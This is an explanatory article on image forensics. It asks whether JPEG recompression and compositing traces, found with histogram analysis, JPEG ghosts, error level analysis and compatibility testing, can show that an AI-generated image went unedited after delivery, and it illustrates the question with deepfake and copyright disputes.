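# Can JPEG recompression and layer-compositing traces verify that an AI-generated image was not altered afterwards?

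## What would it mean to verify that a generated image was not altered?

Image forensics examines digital pictures for evidence of where they came from and what has happened to them since. Much of it relies on marks that ordinary software leaves in pixel data as a by-product. Repeatedly saving a picture as a JPEG, the most common format for photographs on the web, leaves one kind of mark, and combining separate picture elements in an editor such as Adobe Photoshop leaves another. Researchers learned to interpret both kinds in photographs. With AI systems that turn written prompts into pictures, the new question is whether these marks can be used to show that a generated image, meaning one produced entirely by AI, has not changed since the system delivered it.

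Suppose that a humiliating picture of a schoolteacher spreads on a social network, and the teacher's lawyer traces it to a customer of a commercial image generator. The company says its system made the customer a harmless picture, which somebody edited before posting. The customer denies this. The dispute is over whether the company's safeguards failed or somebody made the picture humiliating by hand. Neither side kept the original, so the lawyer, the company and eventually a judge have only the JPEG that the network serves.

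The case is invented, but companies have faced similar ones. In early 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to 4chan and a Telegram channel whose members were using Designer, Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft said it had been unable to reproduce such images with its tools, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*. DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* reported that the company's investigation could not confirm whether Designer had made them. The failure to reproduce them is weak evidence that Designer did not make the images, because generators start from random noise and normally give a different picture each time, the exact prompt may be unknown, and Microsoft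 had meanwhile tightened its filters. Even a successful attempt would show only that the system can make such a picture, not whether somebody had changed this one.

### Same bytes, same pixels, same content

On the strictest reading, "not altered" means that the file matches the delivered one byte for byte. An examiner checks this with a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short number. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number, so if the company recorded the hash on delivery, one comparison shows whether the file has changed. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Authentication* (2021), a draft from a US body that develops standards for forensic laboratories, warns that a matching hash confirms an identical copy but cannot show that the depicted scene is true. That is a serious limit for a photograph, but a generated image doesn't record a real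 scene, so a match is enough to show that it was not altered. However, the match fails even if someone only deletes the descriptive data stored alongside the picture.

A looser definition requires only that every pixel keep its value. Converting a PNG file to lossless WebP, for example, changes the file's bytes but not its pixels. To check, an examiner decodes the file and compares its pixels with the original's, which again requires the original or a hash of its pixels. JPEG complicates the comparison slightly, because two programs may round differently when they decode the same file, so some pixels can differ by one brightness level.

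People in a dispute usually apply a looser standard still, which is whether the picture shows what it showed before. By this standard, an alteration is a change, made after generation, to what the picture shows. Re-saving, conversion, resizing and a platform's re-encoding count as harmless processing, although resizing may leave hardly any original pixels in place. An examiner who has the original can line up the two versions and see whether the differences are spread across the picture, as compression errors are, or concentrated in one spot. The amount of difference is a poor guide, because changing one digit of a date on a generated document may affect a few hundred pixels, while a re-save can affect millions.

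Identical bytes guarantee identical pixels, and identical pixels guarantee identical content. However, the same content can have different pixels, and the same pixels can be stored as different bytes. The schoolteacher's JPEG will probably fail both the byte and pixel tests because social networks tend to re-encode uploads, so failing them is consistent with both the company's account and the customer's. The remaining question is whether the content changed, and without an original to compare, the examiner has to infer the answer from marks in the file.

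OSAC makes a slightly different distinction. It defines altering an image as changing its features with editing techniques, and manipulating it as doing so with the intention of causing misrepresentation. An examiner may therefore report evidence of alteration but not of manipulation. An examiner may also report no evidence of either, but OSAC says this is not definitive evidence that the image is unaltered. Pixels do not record intention, and the schoolteacher's case does not depend on it. That case depends on whether the image was changed and who had it at the time.

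### A different question from "is it AI?"

Most public checks of pictures test whether AI made them. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Trump, Xi, Musk, Altman, Bezos And Others Toasting* (September 2026) examined a supposed photograph of politicians and technology executives at a black-tie event. The fact-checkers ran it through online detection tools, searched for credible copies, found none and concluded that AI had generated it. These tools, called synthetic-image detectors, score a whole picture as generated or photographed. A high score would not help in the schoolteacher's case, since both sides already agree that a generator was involved.

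Some labels do not distinguish images that AI generated from images that AI edited. President Trump posted a before-and-after comparison of a White House column in October 2026, and Google's detection tool flagged it as "made or edited with OpenAI", according to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026). That label would fit both an image generated entirely by AI and a photograph in which AI repaired one column. General-purpose chatbots are no more reliable. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reported that when users asked about an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping, Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot cited insufficient evidence.

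The forensic literature has a more exact way to put the question. Böhme and Kirchner (2016), in *Media Forensics*, treat it as a statistical test. Call the suspect image X, and let pₐ be the probability distribution of authentic images. The analyst decides between two hypotheses:

H₀: X follows pₐ (authentic)
H₁: X does not follow pₐ (forged)

Nobody knows pₐ in full, and it is arguably unknowable, so analysts test pieces of it separately: the scene, the recording device, the file format, and the traces of processing. They expect an authentic image to carry consistent traces of a plausible recording process throughout the signal and no traces of manipulation anywhere.

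For Böhme and Kirchner, the recording process begins with light falling on a sensor. Tiny manufacturing flaws give each camera sensor its own faint noise pattern, and a region where the pattern is missing is suspect. A generated image never passed through a sensor, so it has no such pattern to check. The distribution pₐ must instead describe the files that one particular generator delivers. The company that runs the generator has an advantage because it can draw as many samples as it likes. An outside examiner has to collect samples from a service whose current version may differ from the one that made the picture.

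The same paper draws a distinction that would decide the schoolteacher's case. A social media platform may have recompressed the image, or somebody may have edited part of it and then recompressed it. File structure alone may not show which happened, but the pixel marks might. These marks arise without any preparation, whereas the maker of an image has to add a digital signature or watermark at the start.

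### Who asks

Police laboratories need to know whether an image was altered because a case can depend on whether a depicted person is real. OSAC gives a worked example in which a police department has downloaded images of possible child exploitation. Most of them show no sign of lossy compression, but one portion of a single image shows JPEG's 8-by-8 blocks. The light, scale and depth of field in that portion also do not match the rest of the image. The analyst concludes that someone manipulated the image, and a second analyst independently reaches the same conclusion. Compression is only one of the four inconsistencies, and examiners normally use it this way, alongside other evidence. The blocks would not stand out in a series of heavily compressed images.

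Platforms face the question when they decide what to remove and whom to report, and newsrooms face it when they describe a picture to readers. In court, the answer bears on liability. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, said in January 2026 that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" that Grok had generated, Pakistan Today (2026) reported. Plaintiffs in a US class action allege that Grok made such material, and in July they added Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion generator, as a defendant, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Stability AI publishes its models for anyone to run and generally cannot see the prompts users enter, so in those cases there is no company log to compare with the picture in evidence.

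In a separate suit against Musk's company, the available records may differ greatly between plaintiffs. Three plaintiffs say that Grok posted altered pictures of them publicly on X, so X may well hold the versions Grok delivered. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), the fourth alleges that her father used Grok on pictures of her as a minor, and nobody shared those on X. For pictures like these, an examiner would depend on seized devices and whatever the company kept.

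Copyright offices have a different interest, because US law protects only what humans create. The best-known case concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won Jason Allen a fine art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. His application did not mention AI, but the U.S. Copyright Office knew of the picture from the news and asked how he had made it. According to the Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023), Allen entered prompts and revisions into Midjourney, an image generator, at least 624 times and picked one result. In Photoshop he then erased a crack in the floor, a deformed tower, a dark scar in the cityscape and a blemish in the sky, and filled the gaps with a tool that generates matching content. He also used brushes, blurring and sharpening, and finally enlarged the picture with Gigapixel AI.

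The Office's Review Board refused registration because Allen would not disclaim the part Midjourney had made. It did not decide whether the Photoshop work deserved protection, saying it lacked the information. At an earlier stage of the review, the Office had accepted that the edits contained enough human authorship. The Office knew about the edits only from Allen's own account and from files. It had asked for both the version Allen accepted from Midjourney and the edited version, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Allen has challenged the refusal in federal court in Colorado, where the case was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

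Allen's picture fails all three tests. Its bytes differ from those of Midjourney's file, its pixels differ everywhere because the enlargement recalculated all of them, and its content differs in a handful of places. Allen conceded that the enlargement added no original elements, so it was harmless processing, but it was applied after real alterations. An examiner without the Midjourney file would have to find the repainted patches in the enlarged picture. Locating them would still not be enough for the Office, because the Board doubted that a patch the software had filled in by itself counts as human work.

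### How a generator arrives at pixels

Many image generators do most of their computation on a compact internal code and turn it into a picture only at the end. The original Stable Diffusion, for example, starts with random numbers in a 64-by-64 array, four to each position. A neural network removes noise from this array step by step, guided by the prompt. A decoder then expands the resulting 16,384 numbers into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. At three colour values per pixel, the picture has 786,432 numbers, 48 times as many as the code.

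The decoder doubles the width and height three times, from 64 to 128, 256 and 512. Each doubling copies every value into a two-by-two square, and learned filters then mix each value with its neighbours, which smooths the copies and adds detail. The same arithmetic therefore produces every pixel. The software then rounds the results to whole numbers from 0 to 255 and saves them as a PNG, JPEG or other file.

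AI editing tools built on this design can also compress an existing picture into a code, change part of the code and decode all of it. This produces a fully regenerated edit, in which every pixel is new although only one region looks different. Other tools produce a spliced edit by keeping the new pixels only inside the chosen region and pasting them over the old picture, just as a person does by hand with layers.

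### Layers, masks and flattening

A layer in an image editor is a separate picture element lying over others, like a painted sheet of glass. A mask belongs to a layer and holds one number per pixel, its opacity α, from 0 (the layer is invisible there) to 1 (it hides what lies below). For each pixel the editor computes

C = αF + (1 − α)B

where F is the value in the upper layer, B the value beneath it and C the visible result. With F = 200, B = 100 and α = 0.25, the result is 125. A hard-edged mask jumps from 1 to 0 at the outline of the pasted object, which tends to look cut out. Editors therefore offer feathering, which lets α fall gradually over a band of pixels so that the object fades into its surroundings.

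Flattening computes C for every pixel and discards F, B and α. Photoshop's own file format can keep the layers, but a JPEG holds a single flat image. An examiner with only the flat image has one number for each pixel and colour, but would need three to undo the operation. A value of 125 could come from F = 150, B = 100 and α = 0.5, or from a picture that never had layers. No formula can recover the three numbers from C alone, so an examiner has to detect compositing from statistical differences between neighbouring regions.

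### How JPEG stores a picture

JPEG makes files small by discarding detail that people hardly notice. The software first separates brightness from colour, and often halves the resolution of the colour part. It then cuts each part into blocks of 8 by 8 values, starting at the top left corner, and these blocks form the JPEG grid. The discrete cosine transform turns the 64 values of each block into 64 frequency coefficients. One coefficient represents the block's average level, and the others measure how strongly the block contains patterns of stripes and checks, from broad to very fine.

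Up to this point the software has lost almost nothing except colour resolution. The main loss comes when it divides each coefficient by a number called the quantisation step and rounds the result to a whole number. A program that opens the file multiplies by the step again but cannot recover what the rounding removed, so each coefficient can be off by as much as half its step. Steps are usually larger for fine patterns, and many of those coefficients become zero, which takes almost no space to store.

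The quality setting in a save dialogue controls the step size. In the following example, the steps for quality 50 come from a sample table in the JPEG standard, and those for quality 90 follow the scaling rule of libjpeg, a widely used software library.

| Coefficient in the block | Value before saving | Step at quality 50 | Value after reopening | Step at quality 90 | Value after reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
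| Average level | 237 | 16 | 240 | 3 | 237 |
| Broad stripes | −38 | 11 | −33 | 2 | −38 |
| Finest pattern | 7 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The JPEG standard does not define the quality number, so 90 in one program may not mean the same quantization steps as 90 in another. An examiner can read the steps used in the last save from the file, because every ordinary JPEG stores them in a table. If somebody opens the file and saves it again, the new table replaces the old one, and the earlier steps remain only as a pattern in the coefficients.

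## What does a second JPEG save leave in an image?

A second JPEG save rounds frequency coefficients that the first save already rounded, which leaves gaps or bumps in their statistics that a single save would not produce. An image that has been saved as JPEG, decoded and saved as JPEG again is called double-compressed. Opening a downloaded JPEG in an editor and saving it again is enough to cause this, so double compression alone is not evidence of alteration. The schoolteacher's picture will be double-compressed if the generator delivered a JPEG and the social network re-encoded it, whether or not anybody edited it in between. The trace is useful because an edit made between the two saves usually gives some blocks of the picture a different compression history from the rest.

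### Rounding twice

Take one frequency coefficient, c, and let q₁ and q₂ be its quantisation steps in the first and second save. The first save stores round(c/q₁). Decoding multiplies this by q₁, and the second save divides by q₂ and rounds again, so the final file contains

round( round(c/q₁) · q₁/q₂ )

Each block of the picture has one such whole number for each frequency. An examiner can read these numbers from the file and, for a given frequency, count how many blocks hold 0, how many hold 1, and so on, to make a histogram with one bin per value. After a single save, the counts fall smoothly on both sides of zero, because strong patterns are rarer than weak ones.

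Suppose the first save uses a quantization step of 5 and the second uses a step of 3. Decoding the first file can produce only coefficients that are multiples of 5, and the second save rounds each of them to the nearest multiple of 3.

| Value after first save and decoding | Divided by 3 | Bin after second save |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 6.67 | 7 |
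| 25 | 8.33 | 8 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 |

Bins 1, 4, 6 and 9 are empty, though a single save with a step of 3 would have filled them. For example, a single save would have put an original coefficient of 12 in bin 4, but the first save changes it to 10, which the second save puts in bin 3.

When the steps are reversed, with 3 first and then 5, no bin stays empty because multiples of 3 lie closer together than the bins are wide, but the bins get unequal shares. Bin 0 receives only the value 0, bin 1 receives 3 and 6, bin 2 receives 9 and 12, and bin 3 receives only 15. Bins 4 and 5 receive two values each, and bin 6 receives one. If the original coefficients were evenly spread, bins 1, 2, 4 and 5 would hold twice as many blocks as bins 0, 3 and 6. In a real picture, this up-and-down pattern appears on top of the falling curve.

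A general formula comes from Lin, He and colleagues (2009), in *Fast, automatic and fine-grained tampered JPEG image detection via DCT coefficient analysis*. The number of original whole-number values that end up in bin u is

n(u) = q₁ · ( ⌊(q₂/q₁)(u + ½)⌋ − ⌈(q₂/q₁)(u − ½)⌉ + 1 )

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. For steps of 5 and then 3, the formula gives 5, 0, 5, 5, 0 for the first five bins and then repeats. The length of the repeating unit is q₁ divided by the greatest common divisor of q₁ and q₂, so it is 5 in this case and 3 when the steps are 3 and then 5. If the first step divides the second exactly, as with 3 and then 6, the length is 1 and there is no pattern to find. Because the steps differ between frequencies, one frequency may lack the pattern while its neighbours have it.

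A second save is much easier to detect when its quality is higher than the first's. The step for a block's average level is 16 at quality 50 and 3 at quality 90. A picture saved at 50 and then at 90 fills only three of every sixteen bins, which is easy to detect. A picture saved at 90 and then at 50 has five or six multiples of 3 in every bin, so the counts vary only slightly between bins, and the picture's ordinary irregularity easily hides that variation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Multi-scale Discriminative Networks for Double JPEG Compression Forensics*, called this case a general difficulty for most existing methods and trained a separate neural network for it.

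### The region without the pattern

Lin and colleagues pointed out that a double-compression pattern missing from part of a picture can indicate forgery. If somebody opens a JPEG, replaces part of it and saves the result, the untouched blocks have been through both saves and have the pattern, but the replaced part generally does not. Earlier researchers had suggested that the pattern itself might mean forgery, but Lin and colleagues noted that people often save genuine pictures twice.

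Altered regions usually lack the pattern left by two saves, mainly because of the JPEG grid. A block acquires the pattern only if the second save divides the picture into the same blocks as the first. Material copied from another JPEG, or from elsewhere in the same one, keeps its old grid, which can sit in 64 positions relative to the new one (eight horizontally times eight vertically). Only one position matches, so a pasted region lines up by chance once in 64 times. Material that never was a JPEG, such as paint or the output of a filling tool, has no earlier grid. Even when the grids match, blocks along the outline of the pasted region usually mix old pixels with new ones and lose the pattern.

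An examiner does not know in advance which blocks are which, and the histogram counts all of them together. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate, for each block, how well its value fits the pattern. Untouched blocks should crowd into the tall bins, while edited blocks should fall into any of them at random. Let p be the length of the repeating unit and h(u) the number of blocks in bin u. Within one unit, the method estimates

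P(bin u, if untouched) = h(u) / (sum of h over the unit)
P(bin u, if edited) = 1/p

and the probability that the block is edited is the second number divided by the sum of the two.

Suppose the steps were 5 and then 3, and 1,000 blocks fall in bins 5 to 9, with 320 each in bins 5, 7 and 8 and 20 each in bins 6 and 9. A block in bin 6 gets 0.02 on the first line and 0.2 on the second, so the probability that it was edited is 0.2/0.22, about 91 per cent. For a block in bin 5, the probability is 0.2/0.52, about 38 per cent. This second result is only weak evidence that the block is unedited, because an edited block lands in one of the three fullest bins more than half the time. The method therefore combines the results from several frequencies, leaving out the high ones, where most coefficients are zero. It produces a map with one probability for each 8-by-8 block.

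Any such map has darker and lighter patches. To decide whether the patches were evidence of alteration, Lin and colleagues split the blocks into two groups at the threshold that best separated them. They measured how far apart the groups were and how tightly the suspect blocks clustered, and fed these measures to a trained classifier. They tested it on pictures that students had altered without knowing how the method worked, using every pair of first and second JPEG qualities from 50 to 95 in steps of five. On average, the classifier was right about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This first result dates from 2009, and later versions of the idea soon did better.

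### Aligned and misaligned grids

Sometimes only the pasted part of an image is double-compressed. This happens when someone cuts an object out of a JPEG, pastes it into a picture that has never been a JPEG, and saves the result as a JPEG. The object's old grid is almost certainly out of line with the new one. Cropping a JPEG before saving it again can produce the same mismatch across the whole picture. If an editor trims three columns of pixels from the left edge, the old block boundaries shift three pixels relative to the new grid, and the histogram described above looks like that of a single save.

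Bianchi and Piva extended the block map to these misaligned cases in *Image Forgery Localization via Block-Grained Analysis of JPEG Artifacts* (2012). Their method decodes the picture and cuts it into blocks at each of the 63 other grid positions. The coefficients are spread smoothly except at the position of the old grid, where they cluster around multiples of the old step, slightly blurred by the second save. The method then chooses the position and step that best fit the data, assuming that the picture mixes blocks with and without an earlier save.

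To recognise the clusters, it also needs to know what the coefficients would have looked like without them. Bianchi and Piva estimate this by moving the grid one more pixel, which destroys the trace but hardly affects the picture. Each block then gets a likelihood ratio, the product over several frequencies of

P(coefficient, if the block was saved twice) / P(coefficient, if it was saved once)

A ratio well above 1 points to an earlier save. In the aligned case, the method uses the same ratio with the histogram pattern derived earlier.

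Bianchi and Piva tested the method on 100 uncompressed photographs, processed so that part of each was JPEG-compressed twice and the rest once. The table gives results for pictures in which half the area was double-compressed. The score is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen double-compressed block above a randomly chosen single-compressed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures date from 2012 and are now useful mainly for showing how the score varies with JPEG quality.

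| First quality, then second | Lin and colleagues, aligned | Bianchi and Piva, aligned | Bianchi and Piva, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, then 90 | 0.969 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 60, then 70 | 0.635 | 0.949 | 0.790 |
| 80, then 80 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.526 |
| 70, then 60 | 0.509 | 0.810 | 0.498 |
| 90, then 60 | 0.499 | 0.515 | 0.498 |

When the grids are misaligned, the method also works much less well on small regions. For pictures saved at quality 60 and then 90, it found the wrong grid position in 1 per cent of cases when the double-compressed part covered half the picture, and in 82 per cent when it covered a sixteenth. A pasted face is often smaller than a sixteenth of the picture. The map also gave false alarms in smooth areas such as sky and in saturated areas such as reflections on a car. The method doesn't work at all if the picture is resized between the two saves, because the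 old blocks are no longer 8 pixels wide.

Most of these early tests used qualities in steps of 5 or 10, which hid some of the difficulty. Korus (2018), in *Large-Scale and Fine-Grained Evaluation of Popular JPEG Forgery Localization Schemes*, used every quality from 80 to 100. He made 4,620 test images from 220 realistic forgeries, always with aligned grids and a second quality at least as high as the first. He rated each detector by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the marked region matches the edited one. Lin and colleagues' method scored 0.41, Bianchi and Piva's scored 0.50, and an earlier, simpler method from Bianchi's group scored 0.59. Detectors that look for irregularities in the visible edges between blocks scored below 0.25.

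The best single detectors in the test scored 0.71. They used windows of 32 or 48 pixels and counted the first digits of the coefficients. After one save, small first digits are more common than large ones in a predictable proportion, which a second save disturbs. A larger window contains more coefficients, which makes the statistics steadier, but it blurs the outline of the edit. The scores are out of date, but the limits Korus found follow from the arithmetic and still apply to this kind of evidence. Detection requires the second save's quality to exceed the first's by a margin that grows as the first quality falls. A first save near quality 100 leaves almost nothing to detect, because its quantization steps are so small that the picture could be mistaken for one that was never compressed.

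Neural networks now do much of this work, but they learn from the same trace. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021), for instance, gives its network the pixel values and the frequency coefficients themselves, rather than histograms of the coefficients. It relies on the same 63-in-64 chance that a pasted region's 8×8 blocks are misaligned with those of the surrounding image.

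### Two saves at the same quality

If both saves use the same step, the second rounding changes nothing. Decoding gives a multiple of the step, dividing by the step gives back the same whole number, and the histogram keeps its shape. This is why the scores in the table fall to about 0.5 when the two qualities are equal. Equal qualities are likely in practice, since many programs save at a fixed default quality and somebody may use the same program twice.

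A much smaller error remains because the decoder rounds each pixel to a whole number, changing it by up to half a brightness level, and clips any value below 0 or above 255. In a greyscale picture, the rounding shifts each coefficient by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.29 (1/√12). If the step is 1, this pushes roughly one coefficient in twelve into a neighbouring bin. If the step is 2, about one in 2,000 moves, and if it is 6, practically none do. Clipping can cause larger errors, but only in very dark or very bright blocks.

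Repeated saving at the same quality changes fewer and fewer coefficients. In a greyscale picture, the program processes each block separately by fixed rules, so a block that one save leaves unchanged will stay unchanged in every later save at that quality. The number of changing blocks can therefore never rise. A picture that has been saved twice will change less on the next save than one saved once, and an examiner can test this by saving the file again at the same quality and counting the coefficients that change.

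The count alone is hard to interpret, because a picture with many clipped or finely detailed blocks takes more saves to stop changing than a plain one. Huang, Huang and Shi (2010), in *Detecting double JPEG compression with the same quantization matrix*, derived a separate threshold for each picture by randomly changing a fixed proportion of the coefficients in the re-saved copy and using the result to judge the original count. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *An Effective Method for Detecting Double JPEG Compression*, instead trained a classifier on statistics of the rounding and clipping errors.

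These methods worked best at high quality. *Detecting double compression for JPEG images of low quality factor* (Yuan, Ou and Tian, 2019) reports that they gave no reliable results below a quality of about 70, probably because rounding errors can hardly move a coefficient when the quantization steps are large. Under the libjpeg scaling rule, the smallest quantization step for brightness is 1 at quality 95, 2 at quality 90 and 6 at quality 70. Yuan and colleagues tried to extend the range with low-frequency features, which survive strong compression better.

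A count for the whole image can at best show that it was saved twice, which is common and harmless. To find an edit, an examiner has to see where the coefficients still change when the image is saved again. Zhang, Li and Chang (2023), in *A New Benchmark and Model for Challenging Image Manipulation Detection*, showed this by repeatedly saving an edited image at quality 80. At first, coefficients changed all over the image. With each save, the changes became more concentrated around the edited region, because its blocks had been saved one time fewer and stabilized last. They built a neural network that uses these changes as one of its inputs. To test it, they photographed and edited 200 scenes, making sure that the camera originals had never been JPEGs, because an unnoticed earlier save would have spoiled the comparison.

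### JPEG ghosts

An examiner can also look for an earlier save by resaving the suspect picture at a series of lower qualities and subtracting each result from the picture. If a region was previously saved at quality 60, the difference there shrinks as the test quality approaches 60, and the region appears as a dark patch. The computer scientist Hany Farid described this method in 2009 and called the patch a ghost. *Automated Image Forgery Detection through Classification of JPEG Ghosts* (2012) automates the method.

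The steps from the worked example show how the ghost arises. Blocks saved with a step of 5 and then 3 hold the values 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and so on. Saving them again with a step of 5 moves each value to the nearest multiple of 5, a change of at most 1. Blocks saved only with a step of 3 can also hold values such as 3 and 12, which change by 2. If every possible value is equally common, the average squared change is 0.67 in the first group and 2 in the second. The two groups would differ much less with a test step that matches neither earlier save.

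The ghost belongs to whichever region had the earlier, stronger compression. That region may be an object pasted from a low-quality JPEG into a better picture, or it may be the entire untouched background, in which case the edit shows up as a bright hole in the ghost. The method fails if the earlier save was of higher quality than the last one, for the same reason that the histograms do. It also needs the right grid position, so a thorough search covers 64 positions at each quality. A person would have to look through hundreds of difference images, some of them noisy because of fine texture. A classifier helps because it can check all of them by the same standard.

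### Error level analysis

Error level analysis is the best-known method related to this one, since free websites offer it. The site resaves an uploaded picture once, usually at a high quality such as 95, subtracts the result from the original and brightens the difference until it is visible. Users are told to look for regions that are brighter than the rest, on the theory that a pasted region has been saved fewer times and so changes more.

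The theory is partly sound, because a region that has settled at one quality does change less. But the brightness depends at least as much on what the region shows as on its history. In a patch of clear sky, nearly all the coefficients except the average level are zero, and they stay zero through any number of saves. A brick wall or a line of small print has many nonzero coefficients of various sizes, and each can move by up to half a step. Strong colour edges also change a great deal, because JPEG often stores colour at half resolution. The analysis of a genuine photograph of a street sign against the sky will therefore show a bright sign and a black sky, and a viewer who already suspects the sign will take this as confirmation.

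A ghost search partly avoids this problem because it compares each region with itself across many qualities and looks for a dip at one of them. Error level analysis uses one quality and compares regions with each other, so it cannot tell whether a region is bright because of its texture or its compression history. Its result is also hard to check because there is no set threshold for how bright is too bright. In 2013, an analyst argued, partly from error level analysis, that the World Press Photo of the Year, which shows a funeral procession in Gaza, was a composite. Independent experts brought in by the organisers compared it with the camera's raw file and found that the photographer had lightened and darkened some areas but had not combined pictures. An error level image may suggest where to look, but an examiner should not treat a bright region as evidence of an edit.

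### Compatibility testing

The methods so far estimate how likely a block's history is. Compatibility testing is stricter and checks whether that history is possible at all. In the worked example, a file saved with a step of 5 and then 3 cannot contain a 4 at that frequency, apart from small pixel-rounding errors, so a block that holds a 4 must have some other history. The test applies this reasoning to all 64 values of a block together.

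*Dual JPEG Compatibility* (Levecque, Butora and Bas, 2024) defines a block y as compatible with a processing pipeline F if there is some block x for which F(x) = y. The pipeline might, for example, decode a JPEG that has one set of quantization steps and save it with another. If no such x exists, the pipeline cannot have produced y, and something else must have changed the block. By definition, every block of an untouched image is compatible with that image's own pipeline. The idea comes from the search for hidden messages, which also alter JPEG data slightly, and *Finding Incompatible Blocks for Reliable JPEG Steganalysis* (2024) applies it to that problem.

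In the simplest case, someone decodes a greyscale JPEG and stores the picture without further loss. The examiner knows the pixels y and the quantization steps, and wants the coefficients x that the original file contained. Finding x, or proving that it does not exist, is hard because rounding cannot be undone directly.

Running the decoding backwards gives only approximate coefficients, because decoding rounds the pixels. Rounding moved each of the 64 pixels by at most one half, so the rounded and unrounded blocks are at most √(64 × ¼) = 4 apart. The cosine transform preserves distances, so the true coefficients, multiplied by their steps, also lie within 4 of the approximate ones. At quality 50, every brightness step is at least 10, so at most one multiple of each step lies that close. This leaves at most one candidate block, which the examiner decodes to check whether it gives exactly y.

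At high quality the steps are small, so the number of candidates is enormous. Levecque and colleagues therefore start from the approximate answer, change one value at a time by 1, and always continue from the candidate whose output is closest to the block. If a candidate reproduces the block exactly, the block is compatible. If the search tests every candidate within the limit and none matches, the block is proven incompatible. If time runs out first, the block remains unsolved, usually because it has clipped pixels, for which the limit of 4 does not hold. Among about a million compatible blocks, the search solved every unclipped one within 2,000 iterations, but about one block in 500 was clipped and still unsolved by then.

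In their main test, Levecque and colleagues compressed 20 photographs at qualities 60, 75 and 90, used an automatic tool to repaint part of each, and saved the results losslessly. They scored the methods by balanced accuracy, which averages the percentages of edited and untouched blocks that a method classifies correctly. Compatibility testing scored 99.98 per cent with no false alarms, while three neural networks scored between 67 and 76 per cent. The comparison, from 2024, favoured compatibility testing because only that method was given the exact pipeline.

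Results after a second JPEG save depended on the order of the qualities, as they did with the histograms. The program scored 97.8 per cent on pictures saved at quality 75, edited and saved again at 90, but only 50.4 per cent, about the same as guessing, when the order was reversed. Stronger compression in the second save allows so few possible outputs that nearly every block, edited or not, becomes one that the pipeline could have produced. The guarantee is also weaker after a second save than the scores suggest, because the search space is so large that the program could prove hardly any blocks incompatible within 5,000 iterations. The researchers counted unsolved blocks as edited, and these made up most of the blocks marked as edited.

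Of the methods described here, compatibility testing comes closest to a positive check. A histogram with no irregularity may only mean that the trace was too weak to measure. If every block of a losslessly stored picture is compatible with a known pipeline, that is stronger evidence, because Levecque and colleagues found that edited blocks almost never pass by accident. However, an image still passes if someone replaces whole blocks with others that have the same grid position and quantization steps and were produced by the same software. This is unlikely to happen by chance, because it requires aligned grids and an outline that follows block edges, but a forger who knows the test could do it deliberately. The test also cannot detect changes made before the first save in the pipeline.

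To run this test, the examiner needs the quantization steps of the first save, or a list of likely tables to try. The examiner also needs to know how the software calculated the cosine transform, because programs use slightly different shortcuts whose results round differently. Levecque and colleagues showed this by compressing a picture with one of libjpeg's routines, editing it and then testing it with another routine from the same library. Even at the correct quality, the test classified most blocks as incompatible or unsolved, including unedited ones. An examiner who assumed the wrong routine would therefore report alterations across an unaltered picture. The examiner can try several candidate routines and see which one accounts for the most blocks.

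The published method does not yet handle JPEGs that store colour at reduced resolution, which rules out many files on the web, and testing a large, high-quality picture can take hours. Levecque and colleagues call it a proof of concept. In the schoolteacher's case, the company could supply the details of its own encoder, and the examiner could read the last set of quantization steps from the network's file. The examiner would still have to find out which decoder the network used and how it resized the picture, if it did. If the network saved at a lower quality than the generator, the test would pass edited blocks as well as unedited ones. The test also works only if the picture was a JPEG before the suspected edit, because otherwise there is no earlier pipeline to test the blocks against.

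## What compression history does an AI-generated image start with?

A generated image's compression history begins with the file format in which the service first saves it. Double-compression tests need a JPEG save both before and after the suspected edit. If the service delivered a PNG, which stores every pixel exactly, there was no earlier JPEG save to detect.

### Which formats do image services deliver?

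OpenAI and Google both let developers using their image models choose the output format. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, the default is PNG, but developers can request JPEG or WebP, and OpenAI recommends JPEG when speed matters. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* also lists GIF and SVG, which stores shapes rather than pixels.

According to OpenAI's *Create image*, developers can set a compression level from 0 to 100 for JPEG and WebP images, and the default is 100. It is unclear whether 100 means the strongest or the weakest compression. OpenAI explains that a setting of 50 compresses the image "by 50%", which suggests that 100 is the strongest, but most JPEG software uses 100 for the best quality. An examiner can settle this by requesting a JPEG at the default setting and reading the quantisation steps from the file. A separate quality setting controls how much detail the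 model draws, not how strongly the file is compressed.

Google's Nano Banana image models offer a similar choice of file type. Since May 2026, according to Google, developers have specified it in the same part of the request as the picture's shape and size. The sample requests in Google's *Nano Banana image generation* specify either PNG or JPEG, and several save a requested JPEG under a name ending in .png. Developers often copy such samples, so a file name is poor evidence of format. The first bytes are reliable, because every JPEG begins with the hexadecimal values FF D8 and every PNG with 89 50 4E 47.

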